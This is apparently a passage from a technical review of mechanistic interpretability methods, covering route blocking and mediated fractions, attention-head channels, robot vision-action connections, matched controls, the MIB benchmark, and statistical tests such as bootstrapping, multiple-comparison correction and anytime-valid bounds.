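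Routes can also have opposing effects. If one contributes 6.0 and another −2.0, the total effect is 4.0. Blocking the first leaves −2.0, for a mediated fraction of 1.5, while blocking the second leaves 6.0, for a fraction of −0.5. If the contributions were 3.1 and −3.0, the total effect would be only 0.1 and the fractions would be 31 and −30. Researchers should therefore report the effects as well as the fractions.

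Testing every combination of routes soon becomes impractical, since 25 routes form 300 pairs and over 33 million combinations in total. A researcher can still block each route separately, then the pairs whose routes are most likely to replace each other, then all the claimed routes at once. The joint block needs a control that blocks the same number of unrelated routes, because a larger intervention is more likely to disrupt the network in general.

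### When later layers compensate

Later layers can also respond to the block itself. Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, mention two responses that can hide a component's importance. One is the Hydra effect, described earlier, in which other components act as backups. The other is copy suppression, in which some heads reduce the model's tendency to repeat a word from the prompt. If a researcher disables the component that promotes the word, these heads have less to suppress, so the output changes less than expected.

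Suppose the researcher measures the network's final answer instead of the consumer. The total effect is 4.0, and blocking the representation removes 3.0 of it, but a later head then adds back 2.0. The remaining effect is therefore 3.0, and the mediated fraction is only 0.25. If the researcher repeats the test while holding the later head at its pre-block value, the remaining effect is 1.0 and the mediated fraction is 0.75.

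Both figures are useful. The 0.75 measures what the representation contributed before the later head compensated, and the 0.25 measures how much the network would lose without it. Measuring at the consumer excludes the effect of compensation further downstream, but not of compensation between the representation and the consumer.

### Claimed routes and null routes

Ma and colleagues tested whether the shared code they had found in language models carries information from producers to consumers. They compared 25 claimed routes through the code with 25 null routes, matched on features such as the distance between layers.

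| Test | Claimed routes | Null routes |
|---|---|---|
| Mediated fraction | 0.749 | 0.150 |
| Effect recovered by restoring the code | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Mediated fraction when blocking several consumers | 0.714 | 0.138 |

Blocking a route can remove about 15% of an effect even if the route has no special role, as the null routes show. The difference of about 0.6 between the two groups therefore measures the code's contribution better than 0.749 alone.

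However, the comparison favored the claimed routes, because Ma and colleagues kept a connection only if blocking it reduced the effect and restoring the code recovered it. They discarded about 79% of the candidate connections this way and did not require the null routes to pass the same test. Even if they had measured the fractions on fresh data, they would still have been comparing routes selected for having an effect with routes that were not. The 0.749 therefore applies only to the routes that passed, and the average over all candidates could be much lower.

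Other results make it less likely that selection explains everything. The code came from layer 19 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, between the producers with the most connections (layers 11–18) and the main consumers (layers 22–26), as expected of a mediator. The effects of disabling and restoring components had a correlation of about 0.92, which fell to about 0.09 when the researchers blocked the routes through the code.

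None of these tests shows how the routes work together. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that redundant routes can compensate when one is blocked, and that a full account would require blocking several at once.

### Narrow channels between attention heads

Earlier researchers looked for such routes in a network's weights. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues proposed a composition score, which measures how well the directions that one component writes match the directions that another reads. If *W*₁ is the matrix through which the first component writes and *W*₂ the matrix through which the second reads, the score is

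‖*W*₁*W*₂‖ ÷ (‖*W*₁‖ × ‖*W*₂‖)

where ‖*W*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If each matrix has only one active direction, the score is the absolute cosine of the angle between the direction written and the direction read. It is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles.

The score works less well for whole attention heads, because a connection that uses only a few of the directions a head writes in can score low even when it is strong. A head in GPT-2 Small can write in 64 directions. If it wrote equally strongly in all of them and a later head read only one, the score would be 1/√64, or 0.125, even though the connection along that direction was perfect.

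Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, therefore used singular value decomposition to split each head's matrix into 64 parts, each with a single output direction. They studied the circuit for the task with Mary and John, in which inhibition heads write the signal about the repeated name and a mover head reads it. In inhibition head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6), one part's score with the mover head was five standard deviations above the average. The other inhibition heads also had one dominant part.

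These one-dimensional channels affect the mover head's queries. Merullo and colleagues also found a two-dimensional channel from a head that detects repeated words to the values of the inhibition heads. They found no similarly narrow channel for the one connection through keys they examined.

To test the channels, they removed one part of a head's weights at a time and measured the mover head's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John". Removing the part with the highest composition score generally reduced this difference by 7–14%, but had little effect in one of the four inhibition heads. Keeping only the highest-scoring part of each inhibition head reduced the difference from 0.7 to 0.3. Keeping only the part with the largest singular value reduced it to 0.04, so the strongest direction in a head's weights was not the one that mattered for this task.

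They also replaced a head's entire output with a vector along its channel. Moving the vector one way made the mover head avoid the first name, and moving it the other way made the head avoid the second, whichever name was correct. Intervening on random heads or on other parts of the same heads did not have this effect. This fits the earlier finding by Kevin Wang and colleagues that the signal concerns position.

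Swapping the inhibition channels between matched prompts removed 97.5% of the model's preference for the right name and changed 35% of its answers. Merullo and colleagues cite 111.5% and 45.1% for a direction that Makelov and colleagues had optimised for the task. The inhibition channels did nearly as well, although they came from the model's weights and had not been tuned to make the swaps succeed.

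These experiments are strong evidence that the channels can control the mover head, but they do not fully test mediation. Removing part of an inhibition head's weights changes what it sends to every later component, including any that also influence the mover head. A stricter test would change the repeated-word detector and block the channel only on its route to the mover head.

Merullo and colleagues also used the channels in a harder task, in which a prompt lists several objects, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model must name the missing one. Moving along three channels at once steered the mover head from one object to another. When the researchers chose the setting according to the position of the correct object, accuracy with three objects rose from 64% to 86%. With about nine or ten objects, the regions for different positions became small and fragmented, which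 may help explain why the model does poorly on long lists. Because the researchers used the correct answer to choose the setting, the improvement shows that the channels can raise accuracy but doesn't measure how well the model uses them by itself.

### A subspace shared by many heads

Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, studied a connection through keys that involves many heads. If a prompt contains "A B" and later "A" again, a model can predict "B" in two steps. A previous-token head first records at the position of "B" that "A" came before it. An induction head at the second "A" then attends to "B" because that position holds this information.

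In a two-layer transformer that learned to copy random sequences, the directions written by the first layer and read by the second became closely aligned after about 2,000 training steps. The network began to copy new kinds of sequence at the same time.

Song and colleagues then looked for a common subspace in pretrained language models. They combined the matrices that the induction heads use to compare queries and keys, and kept the main directions, which made up 50 of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2 and a twentieth of the dimensions in the other models. They then edited a quarter of all attention heads. Limiting these heads to reading the shared subspace lowered the models' copying accuracy only slightly, whereas preventing them from reading it lowered accuracy sharply.

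Another experiment tested whether the heads used the same format. Exchanging the matrices among induction heads did little damage, but replacing them with matrices from other heads did much more. Exchanging the writing matrices among previous-token heads gave a similar result. This is good evidence that many producers and consumers share a subspace. But editing a quarter of all heads blocks far more than the routes between these two groups, so the experiment does not measure how much of the previous-token heads' effect the subspace mediates.

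Further results suggest that how much a component matters depends on what other routes are available. Song and colleagues removed 150 induction heads from Llama-3-70B and tested it on school mathematics problems. Accuracy on ordinary problems fell only from 89% to 86%, but on problems with random numbers and with symbols instead of names, it fell from 96% to 61%. When they removed random heads instead, accuracy on these altered problems was 98%. To explain similar results on language tasks, they suggest that memorised facts help on ordinary prompts. But removing 200 induction heads reduced accuracy on the ordinary mathematics problems to 60%, so the alternative route has limits.

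### How persuasion redirects attention

Sun and colleagues traced a longer route in models that answered a multiple-choice question correctly but changed their answer after reading a misleading passage. In Llama-3-8B, one attention head in layer 17 had a particularly large effect. This head copies whichever answer option it attends to, so a passage can change the model's answer by redirecting the head's attention.

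They first replaced this head's output with its output from a run without the persuasive passage, which raised the probability of the correct answer by 47.3 percentage points on average. Replacing only the head's attention pattern, while leaving the values it could copy unchanged, raised the probability by 42.1 points. Most of the head's effect can therefore come from where it attends.

The next question is what changes its attention. Sun and colleagues compared each persuasive passage with a version that replaced the name of the wrong answer with a phrase such as "a person". They then transferred the outputs of earlier attention layers between the two runs and tested the route in two ways:

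- In the freezing test, they transferred the earlier layer's output but kept the later head's attention pattern as it was before the transfer. This blocks the route through the pattern.
- In the replay test, they saved the attention pattern that the transfer had produced and copied it alone into a fresh run. This corresponds to inserting the representation without changing the producer.

Freezing the attention patterns suppressed the changes in the models' answers, and replaying them reproduced much of the effect. Adding other heads from nearby layers generally strengthened both results. The two tests together are better evidence of mediation than either alone. Sun and colleagues found the same general pattern in four model families.

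They also found a single direction at the answer options that controls which option the head attends to. Changing the head's keys along this direction made OLMo 2 and Qwen3 choose the selected option 88% and 90% of the time, compared with 25% for random directions. But the freezing test held the whole attention pattern fixed, so it does not show how much of the earlier layers' effect passes through this direction. Measuring that would require holding only the keys' component along this direction at its base value.

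Sun and colleagues also transferred the outputs of eight earlier heads together, because their separate effects need not add up. In Gemma 3, inserting the heads' outputs from the persuasive run into the run without the name closed 12% of the gap in the probability of the correct answer. The opposite transfer closed 63%. We would expect this if persuading the model required both the heads' outputs and another signal. In Llama-3-8B, the first transfer closed 72% of the gap and the second 46%, which suggests some redundancy. The logits of the two answers followed the same pattern, so the differences do not come only from probabilities being close to 0 or 1.

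### From seeing to moving in robot models

In some robot models, the part that produces a representation is clearly separate from the part that uses it. A vision-language part processes camera images and an instruction, and an action expert plans the movement. The action expert connects to every layer of the vision-language part, so researchers can change what passes through one connection without changing the vision-language computation.

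*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) reports such swaps in three models. The instruction might be to pick up an apple in the base run and a banana in the donor run. The researchers measured how far a swap moved the planned path towards the path for the other object, on a scale where 0 means no movement in that direction and 1 means the whole distance.

| Model | Best single connection | Best three neighbouring connections |
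|---|---|---|
| MolmoBot | over 0.50 | nearly 0.70 |
| π0.5 | over 0.35 | over 0.70 |
| MolmoAct2 | nearly 0.30 | over 0.40 |

Swapping most other single connections had little effect. In π0.5, swapping three connections together had about twice the effect of the most effective single swap, so single swaps alone would have understated the role of this group of layers.

The researchers then tested what information the connections carry. If the apple is on the left and the banana is on the right, the action expert could receive the name of the requested object, the layout of the scene, or the location to reach for. The following donor runs distinguish these possibilities when the base instruction is to pick up the apple.

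| Donor run | If the connection carries the object | If it carries the layout | If it carries the location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana requested, objects exchanged | Robot changes target | Robot changes target | No change |
| Banana requested, same layout | Robot changes target | No change | Robot changes target |
| Apple requested, objects exchanged | No change | Robot changes target | Robot changes target |

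The first donor moved the path by at most 0.022, while the large effects came from the other two. This would happen if the connection carried the location, but also if it carried both the object and the layout. In the second case, the first donor would supply "banana" and a layout with the banana on the left, and the action expert could combine them and still reach left. To separate these explanations, the researchers swapped only the image tokens, only the object's name or only the text within the same layers. The first donor still had an effect of at most 0.05, compared with 0.42–0.88 for the other two, so the vision-language part had probably already computed the location.

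They also built versions of MolmoBot with only three of its 36 connections. After training from scratch, these versions succeeded in 46.7% of 3,000 simulated trials, compared with 46.9% for the original model, and needed 33% less computation. After the same amount of further training, a version with only the connection at layer 24 succeeded in 44.5% of trials, while one with only the connection at layer 12 succeeded in 17.8%.

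This shows that a narrow connection is enough for the task, but training may have changed how the model uses it, so the results do not prove that the original model sent everything through these three connections. The swaps are better evidence about the original model, although they cover only the start of each movement, with 13 pairs of objects and two possible locations.

### What scores from weights can add

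GPT-2 Small has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, which gives 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. Each pair can connect through queries, keys or values, so there are 28,512 possible routes even before dividing the heads into parts. Composition scores can narrow this list without running the model. Merullo and colleagues started from one known inhibition head and used these scores to find many of the other heads in its circuit.

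But a high score shows only that one component can influence another, not that it does so on a particular task. The strongest connection Merullo and colleagues found to the mover head came from head 8.3, yet removing the relevant part of head 8.3 changed the mover head's preference between the names by less than 0.01. Head 8.3 seems to identify likely continuations in other kinds of text, so the connection may be real but irrelevant to this task.

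The basic score also ignores the layers between the two components, so Sun and colleagues estimated how those layers transform an earlier head's output on average. The adjusted scores were generally highest several layers before the decision heads, where transferring activations also had the largest effects. This agreement supports their account, but the adjustment is a linear approximation. Many newer models also encode token positions inside the comparison of queries and keys, so researchers can't calculate the original score for queries and keys in the usual way.

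Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, used activations from one ordinary run, as well as weights, to score how much each component contributes to what later components select. They then removed each component's contribution from the inputs of later attention layers or MLPs and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Within each layer, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 to 0.96 with the drop in prediction quality, in models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

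A component that makes a large contribution may still not matter to the task. Components in the first layer scored high on the prompts about Mary and John, but they scored similarly on control prompts that removed the task. Components in the next few layers that belonged to the known circuit appeared 30–70 percentage points less often on the controls. Researchers can use this comparison to remove poor candidates before they start blocking routes.

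Unlike a learned alignment map, scores computed from weights do not depend on whether swaps succeed. A learned direction is therefore less likely to be an artefact of the search if it matches one that the producer writes and the consumer reads. The researcher still has to block the direction to measure how much of the producer's effect it carries.

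## Controls, networks with known answers, and statistics

A false claim about a representation can pass any of these tests by luck or because the intervention works for some other reason. Researchers estimate how often this happens by comparing the intervention with others that lack the claimed content. They also run the whole procedure on networks whose workings they already know.

### Matched controls

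A matched control is an intervention with the same size, rank and position as the one being tested, but without the claimed content. Suppose a researcher has found an eight-dimensional subspace for the register's value. Each control below tests a different alternative explanation for why intervening on that subspace works.

| Control | How to build it | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Random subspace | Take eight random directions at the same layer and token | Any disturbance of this size would change the answer |
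| Principal components | Take the eight directions along which activations vary most | Any directions that carry much of the variation would work |
| Output gradient | Take the directions along which a small change most raises the predicted answer's logit | The subspace pushes the output towards an answer without carrying the value |
| Null route | Take an unclaimed producer and consumer, equally far apart and equally easy to alter | Any two components at this distance would show the effect |

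A swap in a random subspace usually changes the activation much less than a swap in the recovered subspace of the same rank. In a space of *d* dimensions, a random subspace of rank *k* contains on average only *k*/*d* of a vector's squared length. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 1,536 dimensions, so a swap in eight random ones moves the activation by about √(8/1536), or 7%, of the distance between base and donor. If a swap in the recovered subspace moves it by half that distance, the random swap is about seven times smaller and may fail only because of its size. The researcher should therefore scale the random change up to the same length as the recovered one. This may push the activation outside its natural range, so both versions are worth reporting.

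The researcher also needs at least 19 random subspaces to reach a p-value of 0.05. If the recovered subspace beats all *N* random ones, the p-value (the probability of that result if the recovered subspace were no different from them) is 1/(*N* + 1).

Even a well-matched random control rules out only the weakest rival explanation. In the image network that Chouman and colleagues studied, amplifying their chosen filters succeeded in 76.3% of trials, compared with 6.7% for random filters and 58.9% for filters ranked only by how selectively they respond to the target class. Most of the roughly 70-point gap between the chosen and random filters therefore came from choosing filters that respond to the class at all. The researchers' additional rule, that the target must be a filter's top class, contributed 17.4 points.

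Ma and colleagues used a wider range of controls. On one transplant measure, their recovered code scored about 80, compared with 62 for features from sparse autoencoders and a related method, 54 for the output gradient and 41 for random subspaces of equal rank and norm. The recovered code also altered about 4% of the items that should have stayed the same, compared with 15% for the output gradient, 19% for principal components and 27–28% for random directions. The comparison with the output gradient is especially useful because a recovered direction might plausibly just promote the right answer rather than store a state.

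They also tested a strong reference representation, which they call J-space, and it scored about 82. The experiment therefore doesn't show that their code is the only one that works or that its coordinates are special. If the two subspaces largely overlap, they may be two descriptions of the same thing. The same caution applies when principal components do well, since the register's value might be one of the largest sources of variation.

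Ma and colleagues matched null routes between components to the claimed routes on distance, rank, norm and how easily an intervention could alter them. The claimed routes had an average strength of about 0.62, and the null routes about 0.28–0.34, so roughly half of the measured strength would be expected from a route matched on these properties. As with their mediated fractions, though, the claimed routes had passed a selection that the null routes had not. A fairer design would select both groups the same way on one set of prompts and measure them on another.

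None of these controls repeats the search that found the subspace. Repeating it requires fitting the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network, or to data with the donors' values shuffled.

### Sixteen transformers with known designs

Controls test one result at a time. To measure how often a procedure gives wrong results, researchers need systems whose workings they already know.

Ma and colleagues trained 16 small transformers, each with six layers and 256-dimensional activations. They fixed in advance how information could travel from producers to consumers. Four networks sent everything through one shared bottleneck, four had separate workspaces, four mixed shared and separate routes, and four spread the information over several components. The procedure then had to identify each network's design from its activations and outputs.

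It classified 14 of the 16 networks correctly, but labelled one network with separate workspaces as shared and another as a mixture. It therefore wrongly found a shared code in one of the 12 networks without one, or 8.3%. Ma and colleagues had aimed for less than 5% and marked this criterion as only partly met.

Twelve networks are too few to judge that criterion. The exact 95% interval for an error rate *p* comes from two equations:

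- Lower limit: the probability of at least one error, 1 − (1 − *p*)¹², equals 0.025. This gives *p* ≈ 0.2%.
- Upper limit: the probability of at most one error, (1 − *p*)¹² + 12*p*(1 − *p*)¹¹, equals 0.025. This gives *p* ≈ 38%.

The true error rate could therefore be far below 5% or far above it. A procedure with a rate of exactly 5% would make at least one error in 12 networks about 46% of the time. Even no errors in 12 networks would not have shown that the rate is below 5%, because the one-sided 95% upper limit would still be 22%. Showing it at the same confidence level would take 59 networks with no errors, or 93 with one error.

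The pooled figure also doesn't show where the procedure is weakest. It misclassified one of the four networks with separate workspaces as shared, but never made that mistake with a mixed or distributed network. With one error in four, the interval for the error rate is 0.6% to 81%. Separate codes were also the closest competing explanation in both language models, so this is the error that matters most there.

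The probability that a positive verdict is correct depends on how common shared codes are. Suppose the procedure detects every real one. With a false positive rate of 8.3%, 92% of positive verdicts would be correct if half of all networks had a shared code, but only 57% if one in ten did. With a false positive rate of 38%, the figures would be 72% and 23%.

### Whether built networks resemble trained ones

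These calculations also assume that the procedure does as well on language models as on built networks. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that built networks may be easier, because their designs are simpler than anything large-scale training is likely to produce. They also cite evidence that the way a network is trained affects how easily researchers can detect a mechanism planted in it.

In the built networks, the correct design's description was on average 0.183 nats shorter than the runner-up's. The shared code's lead in the two language models was larger, at 0.216 and 0.294 nats, which is mildly reassuring. However, these figures may not be comparable, because the built networks had a vocabulary of 512 tokens and the language models have over 128,000. A harder test would include near misses, such as a network with two copies of the register's value that almost always agree.

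Other researchers have used known systems to test the measures themselves. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2017 study in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor, whose design is fully known, and failed to recover a meaningful account of how it works.

Méloux and colleagues assembled ten simulated systems, each with an accepted high-level explanation. They broke either the system or the explanation and checked whether each of more than thirty measures could be used to distinguish valid pairs from broken ones. Measures based on observed outputs, input–output responses or decodable information were unreliable. The only reliable measures were causal ones that also tested the parts the explanation left out.

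When an explanation includes the register's value and the instruction but treats the rest of the activation as irrelevant, the researcher should alter the rest too. If the answer changes, the explanation is missing something that matters. Ordinary interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) omits this check and compares only final outputs, so it can be perfect even when an intermediate variable is wrong.

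Their own measure, the causal abstraction error, works as follows:

1. Choose an intervention on the high-level model, or on the parts of the system that it leaves out.
2. If several low-level states correspond to the chosen high-level value, pick one at random.
3. Run both models and measure how far their results differ.
4. Repeat, then combine the differences into one score, for example by averaging.

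This measure passed every test, and its value stabilised after as few as 30 sampled interventions. However, Méloux and colleagues wrote the alignment map for each system by hand, so their results show that the measure can detect a bad explanation when the map is given, but not that it can still do so when a search picks the map with the best score.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

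MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, has one track for circuits and another for causal variables. In the second, researchers submit a map, its inverse and the coordinates they claim hold the variable, and the benchmark calculates IIA.

In a 2025 competition based on MIB, only one team entered the track on causal variables, with two extensions of distributed alignment search. One passes the features through a simple nonlinear function, and the other adds a small neural network during training. The table gives some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). Each cell gives the average IIA over layers in per cent, with the best layer in parentheses.

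| Variable | Whole vector swapped | Distributed alignment search | Simple nonlinear version | Version with added network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A city's continent | 53 (62) | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| A city's country | 47 (53) | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| Carrying the one in addition | 35 (45) | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | not entered |
| Position of the right option | 46 (68) | 77 (91) | not entered | 81 (94) |
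| Label of the right option | 77 (100) | 94 (100) | not entered | 95 (100) |

The new methods did clearly better on facts about cities, but the one entered for addition brought no improvement on that task. The gain on the position of the correct option is uncertain because the private test set for that task has only 50 questions.

Swapping the whole vector is a useful control. It scores 100% on the label in the best layer, presumably because it copies the donor's finished answer, so a perfect score on the label does not show that a method has isolated anything. The best-layer figures are also somewhat inflated, because each is the highest of many scores.

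Arad and colleagues warn that a nonlinear map may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model. The version with the added network did no better on cities than the simpler one, so the extra flexibility does not seem to explain the gain on cities. Even so, false claims cannot be counted with this benchmark, because nobody knows which variables the models use. The best score for the carry variable was 65%, which could mean that the methods missed part of the variable or that Llama often adds without using one.

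The method in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) matched distributed alignment search on MIB when both had the same amount of data and training, and it did so without correct answers or a prepared list of prompt pairs. The researcher specifies only the possible answers and how a swap should change them. The method takes its targets from the model's own probabilities, rescaled so that the possible answers sum to 1. If the model gives one of four labels a probability of 0.70 and the others 0.05 each, the total is 0.85 and the first label's share is 0.70/0.85, or 82%. After a swap, the base run's shares should match the donor's.

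On science questions, this method predicted the model's own answers, including its mistakes, better than a subspace trained on the correct answers. This is an advantage because a claim about how a model works should cover its errors too. Muratore and Mathis also point out that IIA uses the high-level algorithm's predicted answers but not its internal steps. Two algorithms that predict the same answer for every swap therefore get the same score.

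### Resampling families instead of prompts

A large number of swaps may contain few independent observations. Li and colleagues ran swaps in both directions between all pairs of their inputs. With 100 inputs, this gives 9,900 swaps, but one unusual input takes part in 198 of them.

Prompts from the same task family are also related, because they share a generator and a type of state. If each family contributes *m* prompts whose results have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* prompts are worth about

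*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. Ma and colleagues had 3,020 test episodes from three families. With a correlation of only 0.05, these would be worth about 59 independent episodes.

The remedy is to treat the family as the unit. A family-level bootstrap repeatedly draws families at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result each time. The middle 95% of these results form the interval. Ma and colleagues used 10,000 resamples, but three families allow only 27 possible draws. The lowest-scoring family is drawn all three times in about 3.7% of resamples. Because this is more than 2.5%, the interval's lower end is the lowest family's score, and its upper end is likewise the highest family's. Even if the families were a random sample, this range would contain the median of the wider population only 75% of the time. Pairing results by seed, as they did, can reduce other noise,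 but there are still only three families.

Three families can still give useful evidence if their results agree. When Ma and colleagues left out each family in turn, the shared code had lower distortion than the separate codes, by 0.041, 0.038 and 0.047. A t-interval based on these three numbers runs from 0.031 to 0.053, well above zero. The interval is probably too narrow, because any two of the three fits share a training family and the researchers chose the families themselves.

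### Correcting for everything tried

If a researcher tests 64 dimensions that have no effect, each at the 5% level, about three will look significant on average, and the chance of at least one false positive is 96% if the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so a p-value has to be below 0.05/64, or about 0.0008, to count as significant. This limits the chance of any false positive to 5%.

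The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the findings. The researcher ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than its rank × 0.05/64, and counts it and every smaller one as significant. Ma and colleagues found that seven of their 64 dimensions passed, so all seven had p-values of at most 0.0055. They also reported that 18 of 24 planned comparisons passed. The other six mainly concerned secondary checks, and reporting them lets readers see where the evidence is weaker.

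The correction has to cover every candidate the researcher tried. A search over 28 layers, five token positions and four ranks has 560 candidates, even if the paper describes only the best one. Choosing the best candidate on validation data, as described earlier, avoids the need for this correction. For routes, the count should include the candidates the researcher discarded.

### Setting equivalence margins in advance

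Some claims require two results to be nearly the same. For instance, Ma and colleagues claim that their shared code is shorter without being less accurate. Finding no significant difference does not establish this, because a small or noisy experiment may miss a large difference.

In an equivalence test, the researcher first chooses a margin, the largest difference they would consider negligible. They then test separately whether the true difference is above the negative of the margin and whether it is below the margin. At the 5% level, this amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between those two limits. With a margin of 0.02, an interval from −0.015 to −0.001 shows equivalence even though it excludes zero, while an interval from −0.04 to 0.03 includes zero but extends beyond both limits, so it does not show equivalence.

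Ma and colleagues set a margin of 0.02 for differences in distortion. The shared code passed the test, with distortion 0.008 lower on average than the best alternative's. But their main comparison doesn't include a score for an empty code, and without that reference point readers cannot tell whether 0.02 is small.

They also used a wider margin, 0.05, to test whether the shared code was not appreciably worse than the alternatives. Yet they present a smaller gap as meaningful, the average of 0.042 by which the separate codes fell behind on new families. A single margin, justified before the experiment, would avoid this inconsistency.

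In their comparison with J-space, they describe the two representations as practically equivalent but report a non-significant result from an equivalence test. Only a significant result in such a test supports equivalence, so theirs leaves the question open.

### Bounds that allow early stopping

Ordinary confidence intervals assume that the researcher fixed the number of tests in advance, but people often check results as they come in and stop when the results look good. With ten evenly spaced checks, an ordinary 5% test gives a false positive about 19% of the time.

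In *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026), the researcher first states which inputs and interventions the claim covers and chooses a score between 0 and 1. The method then estimates the average score over all of those inputs and interventions, with bounds that remain valid however often the researcher checks.

In one example, GPT-2 Small runs on a corrupted prompt from the task with Mary and John, with 13 attention heads restored to their values from a normal run. This recovered 97.2% of the normal behaviour on average. How many tests would show, with 95% confidence, that the true average is at least 90%?

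If the researcher fixes *n* in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of √(ln(2/0.05) / (2*n*)). Reducing this margin to 0.972 − 0.90 = 0.072 requires 356 tests.

Asiaee divides the 5% error rate among all possible stopping points to allow checking at any time. The share for the check after *n* tests is 0.05 × 6/(π²*n*²), and these shares add up to 0.05 over all *n*. After 1,000 tests, the margin is 0.095 and the lower bound is 0.877. After 1,875 tests, the margin is 0.0717 and the lower bound just reaches 0.90.

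A second method also allows continuous checking but needed only 102 tests. It treats each possible average *m* as the odds in a betting game. The researcher starts with one unit of money and, after each score, multiplies it by

1 + *bet* × (*score* − *m*)

The size of each bet depends only on earlier scores. If *m* is the true average, the game is fair, and the chance of ever turning one unit into 20 is at most 5%. The researcher can therefore rule out *m* once the money reaches 20 units.

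If *m* = 0.90 and every score is exactly 0.972, then with the largest bet that Asiaee allows, 0.5, each test multiplies the money by 1 + 0.5 × 0.072 = 1.036. The money passes 20 after 85 tests. The actual experiment took slightly longer because the scores varied and the bets had to increase gradually. Betting needs fewer tests here than Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for the worst case, because the scores vary little.

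Testing several circuits requires a stricter threshold. With five circuits and a Bonferroni correction, the money has to reach 100 instead of 20, which would take 131 tests in the simplified example.

### Looking for failures without biasing the score

A researcher who finds a failure will often want to test similar cases. These extra tests can distort the average, but weighting corrects it. Suppose that 1% of the interventions covered by a claim use code prompts and always fail, while the rest always succeed. The researcher draws 70% of tests from the full population and 30% from a special sample in which half the interventions use code prompts. Code prompts then make up 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 50% = 15.7% of the tests, so the unweighted failure rate is 15.7%, compared with 1% in the full population.

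To correct this, the researcher multiplies each score by the intervention's probability in the full population divided by its probability in the tests. For code prompts, the weight is 0.01/0.157, or 0.064, which brings the failure rate back to 1%. The bounds remain valid even if the researcher changes the special sample in response to earlier results, as long as each change comes before the next score.

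Targeted sampling, which chooses tests based on past failures, did not save tests on average in Asiaee's experiments, which evaluated simplified versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits. Ordinary sampling took a median of 88 tests to show that a poor version fell below 70% agreement with the original, while targeted sampling took 118. Ordinary sampling took 1,217 tests to show that a better version reached 90%, and targeted sampling took 3,800. The main benefit of targeted sampling is that it lets researchers examine suspected failures without invalidating the overall score.

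The choice of interventions can matter much more than the statistical method. One simplified network agreed with the original 99.0% of the time when each retained unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% when the chance was 50%. A certificate for swaps at the 10% rate would not cover swaps at the 50% rate.

A certificate also does not show that the claimed explanation is correct. Asiaee distinguishes estimating a score reliably from establishing that the score captures the network's causal structure. When two networks agreed on every intervention, the betting method certified at least 90% agreement after 64 tests. An alignment map that performed the network's computation itself could produce the same certificate after just as few tests.
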